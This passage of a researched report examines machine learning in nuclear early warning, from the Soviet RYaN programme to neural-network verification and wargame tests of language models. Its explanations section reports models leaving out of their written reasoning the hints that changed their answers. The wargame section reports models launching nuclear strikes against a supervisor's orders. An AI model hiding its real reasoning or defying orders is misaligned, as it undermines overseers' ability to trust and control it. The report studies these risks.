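Secrecy makes these collections even smaller. Recordings from a warning sensor reveal what it can and cannot detect, so governments have good reason to classify them. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, most publicly available forecasting models lack access to sensitive or classified information. Officials with clearances face barriers too. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, a later commander of US Strategic Command, complained that intelligence data were often "stovepiped" in individual agencies and commands. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought the spread of AI in national security might make this worse, because agencies would start to compartmentalise training data as well.

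Suppose three agencies each hold 100 confirmed examples of a rare event. By the 3/T reasoning used for false alarms, a system that gets one agency's 100 examples right has an error rate below about 3%, and one that gets all 300 right has an error rate below about 1%. Pooling the examples helps less if the agencies recorded the same events, because three recordings of one launch are not three independent examples.

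Balakrishnan and colleagues also warn that the more databases an organisation merges, the harder it becomes to trace, protect and check the contents. They propose training separate models on data of different classification levels and letting analysts compare the outputs. This avoids moving the data, but each model learns from only part of it. Governments may hold far larger collections than the public literature suggests, but even a secret collection cannot include records of a large nuclear attack, because none has happened.

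### RYaN, a Soviet attempt to calculate the risk

The Soviet Union once tried to calculate how close the United States was to launching a first strike. The main American account of this effort is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the National Security Archive (2015) obtained after a 12-year fight. Much of the review's description of the Soviet system is second-hand, from intelligence reports and defectors.

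In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. The review calls the model VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", while most other accounts call the whole warning effort RYaN. The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees fed in new data.

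The model set American power at 100. Its experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike with a score of 60, though 70 was desirable, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

This may have been a fair measure of Soviet weakness. But the inference from weakness to attack rested entirely on the KGB's premise that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. No one could test that premise, because the model had no example of a first strike. The peaceful years that followed could not correct it either, because they were consistent with both an accurate model and a useless one.

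In 1981 the KGB added a worldwide search for signs of attack. Yuri Andropov, its chairman, told a conference in May that the new American administration was preparing for war. He then ordered a special unit to have its first instructions for officers abroad ready by November. The unit asked for more time but was refused, and some officers thought the haste had produced poor instructions. Officers abroad had to watch, among other things, the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

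The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) shows how detailed the search for warning signs became. The signs it lists include many official cars parked at the White House, officials leaving dinners unexpectedly or returning early from holiday, and government employees working on Sundays. Most of these could just as easily occur during a domestic political crisis.

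In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer studied the programme through the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. The catalogue contained 292 indicators, and in 1986 the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch reported that it could cover 226 of them. Fischer notes that some, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, mirrored how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war. Unlike the elements of the computer model, the indicators apparently had no weights, and the files do not show how many would have amounted to a warning.

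The way officers gathered the data made the problem worse. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, officers abroad had to report alarming signs even when they doubted them. Moscow then became alarmed by the reports it had asked for and demanded more. A machine-learning system trained on such reports would have reproduced the KGB's expectations while appearing to confirm them independently.

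Some Soviet officials saw that the signs on the list were unreliable. In August 1984 the KGB general Lev Shapkin told East German colleagues that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily produce all the signs (Wolf, 1984, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*). The signs could also appear without an attack. A KGB report for November 1987 found that Western activities, apparently military exercises, had touched on "basically all aspects" of the indicators. According to the History News Network, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had publicly acknowledged in 1983 that his country could not tell a NATO exercise from a real attack.

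Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid, and that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" in 1983. It suspected that a seemingly scientific number had appealed to the leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers. But it found no evidence that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, had based any contingency plans on the model. Fischer reads the East German files as showing nervousness rather than panic, and the last chairman of the KGB dismissed the programme as "window dressing". The case is therefore stronger evidence that a warning system can go uncorrected for years when there is no ground truth to check it against than that this one nearly caused a war.

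### When the data in use differ from the data in training

The designers of RYaN relied on the last world war to predict the next one. Systems that learn from data are similarly vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise missiles from ballistic trajectories. Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile coasts like a thrown stone, so a few measurements of its position and speed are enough to predict the rest of its path. A hypersonic glide vehicle also goes up on a rocket, but then glides through the upper atmosphere and can turn. If it turns by 10 degrees and flies another 3,000 kilometres, it ends up about 500 kilometres from where a straight course would have taken it. Correll lists such weapons among the new threats.

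A system that recognises launches by their heat would probably still work, because the booster is an ordinary rocket. The trajectory classifier would later receive a track unlike any missile in its training data. It might label the object as an aircraft or a sensor error, or predict the wrong target. It might also report high confidence in the wrong label, because a standard classifier divides its confidence among the categories it was built with, even when the object fits none of them. A rule written for ballistic missiles would fail too, but an engineer could read it and see that it did not cover gliding.

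War changes the data even if the weapons stay the same. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, point out that crises and wars are rare and usually unlike one another, so most training data describe peacetime. The same event can also mean different things in peace and war. They suggest that a system might learn to treat a massive cyberattack as grounds for a nuclear response, but in a war that had already killed thousands, an enemy that chose a cyberattack over a missile strike might be trying to de-escalate.

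Another of their examples is a warning system that loses contact with several sensors, which could be caused by a technical fault or an attack. In peacetime records, nearly every such loss is caused by a fault, so a system trained on them might ignore the loss of radars that an enemy had just destroyed. Developers could add simulated nuclear attacks in which the sensors always fail first, but the system might then learn that failing sensors mean a nuclear attack. In a conventional war, an enemy might jam the same sensors to protect its conventional missiles, and the system would raise a false alarm of a nuclear attack. More peacetime data would not show which response is right.

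Conventional software can fail in a similar way. In 1983, the Soviet Oko satellites mistook sunlight for missiles in conditions that their designers had not allowed for. Petrov doubted the system partly because he knew it was new and relatively untested, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

### Substitutes for real attacks

Developers can try to make up for the missing examples in several ways, each of which puts an assumption in their place.

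**Synthetic data** are artificial examples, such as computer-made pictures. Using them depends on someone already knowing what the rare thing looks like. This is reasonable for a known object such as a munition, which has a fixed shape that anyone with a specimen can measure. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes how investigators of war crimes in Syria found too few pictures of cluster munitions to train a model. The computer vision group VFRAME made 10,000 artificial images of the weapon and its blast sites, and researchers used them to search 350,000 hours of video. People confirmed the results, but the guide gives no error rate.

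Comparisons suggest that synthetic images work better as a supplement to real ones than as a replacement. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) cites clear gains in earlier work that added synthetic samples to real ones. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) reports two experiments in which classifiers trained on generated images did worse than classifiers trained on real ones. In one of them, the real images came from the same collection used to train the generator. For a large nuclear attack, developers have no real examples to supplement. They also can't check synthetic data against real attacks, although *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, says the main test of such data is how well they capture the features of real extremes.

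**Physics-based simulation** calculates examples from the laws of motion. It assumes that the simulator includes everything that matters about the missile, the sensor and the surroundings. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating space engineering and operations, describes a simulator that produced about 200,000 records of satellites that kept their orbit, raised or lowered it, or made a large change in speed. A classifier trained only on these records scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on both precision (the share of its answers for a class that are correct) and recall (the share of the class's members that it finds).

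A classifier that scores well on simulated data may do worse in real use, even if the simulation's physics is perfect, because designers can make rare events as common as they like. If half the simulated records contain a manoeuvre, 95% of the classifier's alerts might be correct. Manoeuvres are much rarer in real use, so most of its alerts there could be false, as with attack warnings.

Physics alone is also not enough to simulate an enemy missile's flight. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) uses a simulated flight path to develop a neural network that predicts where a manoeuvring missile will go. Physics limits how sharply such a missile can turn, but its operators choose when and where it turns. The simulator's designers have to guess those choices, so a network that predicts simulated flights well may still predict real ones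 badly.

**Transfer from conventional missile defence** means training a system on the many real launches of shorter-range missiles in recent wars, then adjusting it with the few available examples of long-range ones. This assumes that the features that identify one kind of missile also identify the other. That is plausible for the heat of a rocket engine, although a long-range missile burns for longer and flies much higher. But it cannot be taken for granted, since one of the image experiments found that simple transfer from generated pictures to real ones reduced accuracy. Conventional wars might also supply examples of salvos, decoys and jammed sensors, which tests lack, but they would provide little evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would combine these in an attack on another's nuclear forces.

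**Anomaly detection** needs no examples of attacks, because the system learns what normal readings look like and flags departures from them. It relies on normal conditions staying much the same and on an attack looking different. Neither is certain, because a new satellite or an unusual exercise would also be flagged, and an enemy could disguise its preparations as routine. Even a selective detector would produce many harmless alerts. If it had flagged the most unusual 1% of the 3,850 American warning conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted over 18 months, officers would have received about two alerts a month, none of them caused by an attack.

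The method suits cybersecurity better. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025) concerns a live research reactor, PUR-1. Earlier teams had used measurements from the reactor to detect false data and replay attacks, in which an intruder plays back old readings to hide what is happening. According to the paper, most comparable models for nuclear plants learn from simulations, few have handled noisy data from real plants, and widespread use is years away. But researchers can stage an intrusion at a small reactor, record and label it, then try a harder one. Defenders of NC3 networks can do the same on test equipment, which may be one reason why cybersecurity is further advanced there than attack warning.

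## What can be proved or explained about a learned system

Nobody can test a learned system on a real nuclear attack, so engineers would like to work out how it will behave by analysing the system itself, as they do for some conventional software. They can prove narrow mathematical statements about neural networks, the kind of learned system most often used on sensor data. But nobody knows how to express "this network recognises an attack" as a mathematical statement that could be proved.

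### How engineers approve ordinary software

Nuclear weapons have their own approval procedures, but the public standards for civil aircraft show more clearly how engineers justify relying on critical software. Developers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, because code that matches no requirement may do something unintended. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

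A simple rule, such as an alert whenever two sensors report within ten seconds of each other, fits this procedure well. An engineer can point to the line of code that compares the two times and test it with reports 9, 10 and 11 seconds apart.

The usual methods of checking software work poorly for neural networks. The program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which engineers can trace and test as they would any other code. But processing a single picture uses nearly every line of that program, so engineers can test the code completely and still learn almost nothing about what the network recognises. That depends on its weights, the internal numbers set in training. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies writing an aviation standard for machine learning, contrasts learned models with conventional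 software. Engineers design conventional software for other people to read and audit, but nobody can directly trace a learned model's low-level design to the functions it serves, so an auditor looking at one of a million weights could not name the requirement behind it.

### Aviation standards in 2026

Aircraft makers want to use machine learning despite this problem. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the example of seeing in poor visibility, a task that conventional engineering cannot readily handle. The standards bodies formed a joint committee in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out the industry's concerns. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that existing standards were not adequate for certifying AI in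 safety-critical systems.

The committee has not finished the replacement. In August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments on a draft and hoped to publish in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in autumn 2026, with a target date of 31 December.

The first edition of the new standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation ranks software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety, and developers cannot use the new standard for levels A or B. The standard might cover a system that predicts when an antenna needs repair, but not one that warns of nuclear attack, which would surely be level A on this scale.

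SAE International and EUROCAE also tie safety to performance, so a model passes if it reaches a set threshold with an acceptable error rate. Hays describes nuclear surety as "leaving no margin for error". That ideal makes an openly stated error rate hard to defend, even though no real system meets it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules for trustworthy AI. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leave generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", including controls on how developers collect, select and label data. The declared domain of a nuclear warning system would have to include a large attack, for which there are no data.

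### Proving a property of a small network

Engineers can use mathematical proof to examine the weights themselves. They first choose a region of possible inputs, such as every picture that differs from a given one only slightly in brightness, and specify which outputs would be unsafe. A verification tool then tries to find a counterexample, meaning an input in the region that leads to an unsafe output, or to prove that none exists. Random testing cannot replace the proof, because the region contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

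A very small network is enough to show the method. Suppose its only input, x, is the difference between an object's measured speed and the typical speed of a missile, in some convenient unit. The network has two hidden nodes, which calculate intermediate values, and one output:

- first hidden node: a = max(0, x)
- second hidden node: b = max(0, −x)
- output: y = a + b

The function max(0, …), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a common building block called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose the system raises an alert when y is 1.5 or less. The engineer wants to prove that it raises the alert for every x between −1 and 1, which means y must never exceed 1.5 in that range.

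The quickest method is to track ranges. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range includes values above 1.5, so the proof fails, even though there is no counterexample. The range is too wide because it includes the case where a and b both equal 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, b is zero and y equals a, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, a is zero and y equals b, which is also at most 1. These cases cover the whole region, so the property holds for all of its infinitely many inputs. The property fails if the engineer widens the region to between −2 and 2. One calculation is enough to check this, because x = 1.8 gives y = 1.8 and no alert.

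Tools for larger networks combine the same two steps. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they replace each operation with one that works on a simple geometric shape guaranteed to contain every true output. If everything in the shape is safe, the network is safe. If not, the tool has to tighten the shape or split the problem.

Splitting can take a lot of computation because each ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools for large networks are therefore usually "sound but incomplete". In principle they never prove a false statement, but they may fail to settle a true one.

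### From aircraft advice to image classifiers

The best-known early success in verifying neural networks is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, while earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 in a single layer. The method allowed the ReLU equations to be violated temporarily during the search, corrected violations one by one, and split a node into two cases only when necessary.

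They proved, for example, that a network would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never report it if the aircraft was close and on a collision course. Some later runs on these networks took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, three tools settled all 186 standard questions about these networks, with a time limit of under two minutes per question. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

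*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results on seven sets of questions show what such tools can now handle.

| Network | Weights and other learned numbers | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
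| ACAS Xu collision advice | 13,000 | Advice is safe in stated situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimate responds sensibly to sensor changes and stays within limits | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings keep the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels keep the same label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
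| Medium image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes keep the same label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes keep the same label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Very small changes keep the same label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size is not the main obstacle to such proofs, whose difficulty also depends on the network's structure and on how much of the input may vary. The tool settled every question about VGG-16, which has 138 million learned numbers, but left more than a third unsettled for transformers with fewer than 80,000. In some of the VGG-16 questions, only one pixel could change. The proposers had removed the easy cases from the transformer set, so 123 out of 200 understates how often such proofs succeed. Even so, the result matters for language models, which are also transformers but have billions of learned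 numbers.

The sentence classifier was the competition's closest test to language use. It detects when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and it flags risky medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes this list as input. In 662 of the 1,080 regions, each drawn around a sentence and its rewordings, the tool found a point that the classifier misclassified, though that point may not correspond to a sentence anyone could write.

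Verification tools also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the question set's proposers warn that it may not expose false proofs, because they removed most cases with counterexamples. Many of the tools' methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The organisers eventually aim to require each tool to supply a proof whenever it reports that there is no counterexample.

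### The property nobody can write down

Engineers could state useful properties for ACAS Xu because its five inputs describe the two aircraft in physical terms. "Close and on a collision course" can be written as a range of values for those inputs. The input from an infrared satellite is an array of brightness readings, and nobody can define which arrays show a missile. Such a definition could itself serve as a rule-based detector, and the network would be unnecessary.

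"Attack" is even harder to define than "missile". The same rocket on the same path could be a test, an exercise or the first shot of a war, as with the Soviet submarine launches of March 1980. Sensors can't distinguish these cases, because the difference is in what another government has decided.

Researchers therefore mostly prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. A classifier whose answer changed with a trace of sensor noise would be useless for warning. But a robust answer can still be wrong. The two vision transformers in the competition correctly labelled only about 60% of ordinary test pictures. If a network had mistaken the sunlit cloud of September 1983 for a missile, a robustness proof would only have shown that it would make the same mistake with slightly brighter or dimmer clouds.

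The changes covered are also often tiny. One set of questions in the competition concerned a camera that moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A real satellite image of an attack could differ from every training image by far more than that.

Engineers can also prove limits on a network's output. They might show that a predicted impact point never lies beyond the missile's range, or that confirmation by a second sensor never lowers the reported confidence. These properties would rule out some absurd errors, but a network with all of them could still raise false alarms or miss an attack.

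A more ambitious approach uses a second network to describe the inputs. In an example from Ladner and colleagues, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. A second network generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The tools could then check whether the steering stayed within set limits for every view in a region. The winning tool proved this in 59 of 60 cases and found a counterexample in the other.

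This extends the proof from small changes in pixels to realistic changes in the scene, but only for scenes the second network can produce. Engineers can compare generated scenes of a taxiway with as many real photographs as they like, but to generate scenes of a nuclear attack, the second network would have to learn from tests and simulations. The proof would then rest on the same assumptions as any other use of synthetic data.

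### Proofs for the code around the network

Most of the software in a warning system would remain conventional even if a network did the classifying. The conventional software would receive sensor data, format messages, check codes and draw displays. Engineers can specify many of these tasks exactly. Apple, for instance, has published proofs that its versions of two encryption-related algorithms match the US federal standards that define them.

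Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Specialists produced landmark examples such as the verified compiler CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates to 2005, but the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI has changed this quickly. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account from the software-proof company Galois, found that Anthropic's model could complete many complex steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, though it first had to repair bugs in some of them.

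Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that even a model that makes things up can produce a reliable proof, because a small, separate program checks every step and rejects any invalid one. AI has also helped to build tools for verifying neural networks. A team at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent to create Vibecheck in two months, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition with no recorded errors.

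A proof can pass the checker even if the statement it proves is not the one people wanted. Anthropic's proof for one library shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This helps protect against hackers, but it doesn't show that the library's answers are correct. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that mistakes in the definitions behind a proof had weakened a theorem. The company would now write such definitions by hand and use the model only for the proofs.

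Proving that existing code is correct also requires mathematically precise definitions of the expressions in its programming language, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that old languages may lack such definitions.

Nuclear command could still benefit from proofs about conventional software. Hays quotes a policy statement from Congress that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the validation of communication from command authorities". Whether a message carries the right code has an exact answer, so engineers can check it with conventional software and prove that the software is correct. A similar proof could have covered one weakness exposed in June 1980, when displays accepted messages after a faulty component had corrupted their missile counts. Such proofs do not make the network's own outputs more trustworthy, but they reduce the number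 of other things that could go wrong.

### Explanations for an officer with minutes to decide

Even if nobody can prove that a network is right, an officer might be able to find out why it raised an alarm. One common method colours the parts of an image that most affected the answer. If a learned classifier had raised the alarm in 1983, the coloured image might have shown that it was reacting to the edge of a cloud. A language model can generate a written explanation of its answer. Either kind of explanation could save time, provided that it reflects what the system did.

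Researchers have found that explanations of a learned system often fail to reflect what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, erasing what the networks had learned. Some popular methods for mapping which parts of an image influenced a network's output still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Other methods produced different maps, but that does not prove their maps are complete or easy to interpret.

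A model's written reasoning can mislead too. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the researchers could check for the omission only because they had planted the hint themselves, so officers in a real crisis could not use the same check.

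Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues likewise warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that people may be unable to audit with high confidence the basis of a military model's decisions, which makes its failures harder to detect. Even a faithful explanation would come from the same system as the alarm and rely on the same data. When only a few minutes are available, direct sensor readings like those that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 are probably more useful than an explanation of the network's reasoning.

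Explanations are more useful to engineers, who have months to study them before the system enters service. Engineers might discover that a classifier recognises the scenery around a test range instead of the rocket. They could then correct the training data and test whether the change worked.

### Enclosing a learned part in simple checks

Engineers can also limit the damage a network does when it is wrong. In this design, often called run-time assurance, a simple monitoring program checks the network's output during operation. If the output breaks a rule, the monitor rejects it and switches to a simpler backup. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor, the switch and the backup work.

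DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported this approach in its Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network guided an aircraft along a taxiway while several different monitors checked for danger. The surrounding system kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects.

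That was an advance because it did not depend on proving the network correct. But it has not settled the question of approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time assurance and still called for new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

Taxiing suits the method because engineers can define danger as leaving the taxiway, and the aircraft can usually stop. A warning system has no equivalent safe response, because blocking a true alarm fails the "always" requirement and passing a false one puts "never" at risk. The monitor can check that a reported track obeys the laws of motion, or that the display shows as many missiles as the sensors detected, but it cannot check whether the network has correctly recognised an attack, because nobody can write the definition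 this would require.

Designers could let the network comment on alarms from the existing rule-based system but never suppress them. A mistake by the network could not then delete a genuine alarm, although a misleading comment might still persuade officers to dismiss it. But officers would receive as many false alarms as before, and filtering those out is one of the main reasons to use machine learning in a warning system. Letting the network suppress alarms would reduce the number of false ones that reach officers, but testers would again need real attacks to show that it never suppressed a genuine one.

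## How language models behave when tested in simulated crises

Engineers cannot write down what counts as a missile, and defining good advice in a nuclear crisis is even harder. To learn how a language model would advise in one, researchers therefore put it in a simulated crisis and record what it chooses. The results, which have produced alarming headlines, depend heavily on the rules of each simulation, and a model often gives different answers to the same question.

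### What a nuclear staff might use one for

A language model could summarise intelligence, draft options for a nuclear staff or play the adversary in an exercise, all without controlling a weapon. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It adds that language models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders see.

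The Pentagon has a strategy for connecting the armed services' command networks and using AI to sort and analyse the incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to include nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A model that officers adopted for conventional planning could reach nuclear staffs that way.

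Officers can check a language model's summary against the original reports, but they can't test its recommendations in a real nuclear crisis. Wargames became the usual substitute in public research because armed forces already use them to rehearse decisions and researchers outside government can run them without secret data.

### The 95% figure

The most widely reported experiment appears in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move and announced an intention. Both sides then acted at the same time, and their actions could differ from what they had announced.

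The models chose from 30 described actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models did not see.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games (20 out of 21). Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) is typical of the coverage. The 95% figure counts games in which at least one side reached a value of 450, which stands for a tactical strike on a military target. But values above 450 also include two actions that only threaten a strategic strike. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. If none of those games went on to a strike, the number of games with actual nuclear use would fall to 17, still a large majority.

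All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level. A game in which a model played itself counts twice.

| Level | What it includes | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more | Nuclear alerts, deployments and demonstrations, and everything below | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or more | Tactical strikes, and everything below | 86% | 79% | 64% |
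| 850 or more | Threats to destroy cities, and all-out war | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Some of these moves were accidents built into the simulation. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% risk that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps higher, and 86% of games had at least one such accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, as it had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

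*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, objects that Payne's charts count these accidents as the models' behaviour. The totals combine the models' choices with the effects of the accident rule, so they overstate what the models chose, although Payne explains the accidents in the text and real crises have accidents too.

Some reports were also imprecise about the result on deterrence. Axios wrote that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but Payne's 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including alerts and threats. After actions at 450 or above, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time.

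### Rules and briefings that favour escalation

In Payne's game, the side that escalated further on a turn usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game outright. Payne finds it puzzling that no model used any of the eight actions that involved a concession. He suggests that training might make models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's scoring, a side that conceded would normally lose territory. The models did sometimes stand down, returning their forces to their starting positions in 6.9% of choices.

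Several briefings also included pressure to act. In one scenario, both sides read that the enemy was about to strike, that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that launched in this scenario was therefore partly following the briefing.

Payne replies to a similar objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models, by pointing out that they behaved very differently from one another under the same conditions. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. This was the only one of the 21 games to stay below 450. It shows that the rules did not force anyone to use nuclear weapons, but not how much they encouraged it. Testing that would require running the same scenarios with neutral briefings and a reward for settling.

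The most troubling result for nuclear staffs is that GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight of its games with a deadline but in only one of its six games without one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another. He concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the one with the imminent strike, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Repeating the games with the same scenario and changing only the deadline would be an easy way to separate the two.

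Payne's tournament also had no human players. People escalate in wargames too, since there are no real casualties, so the 95% figure cannot show that models are more aggressive than officers would be under the same rules. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared earlier language models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that they could be more aggressive. Both note that changing the scenario changed the models' responses.

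### From the early experiments to newer models

The first well-known study was by Rivera and colleagues in 2024. As Fujimoto and Benz describe it, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as the leaders of invented nations while another model described the consequences of their actions. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some.

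Those models are long out of date, but the concern remains with later ones. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, and found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. According to Fujimoto and Benz, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This is more worrying than a high rate of escalation, because strategists can argue about whether an escalation was wise, but a launch against orders is plainly an error and violates the "never" requirement.

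### Same question, different answer

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test in 2026. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. In the 76 that concerned escalation, the model had to recommend one of five courses to a named nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

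The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

Part of the gap between a rate of 1.9% and nuclear use in almost every one of Payne's games arises because each game contains many choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 choices a game. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from Payne's rules, the pressure in the briefings and the way each side responded to the other. Headline rates from different experiments are therefore comparable only if they count the same thing.

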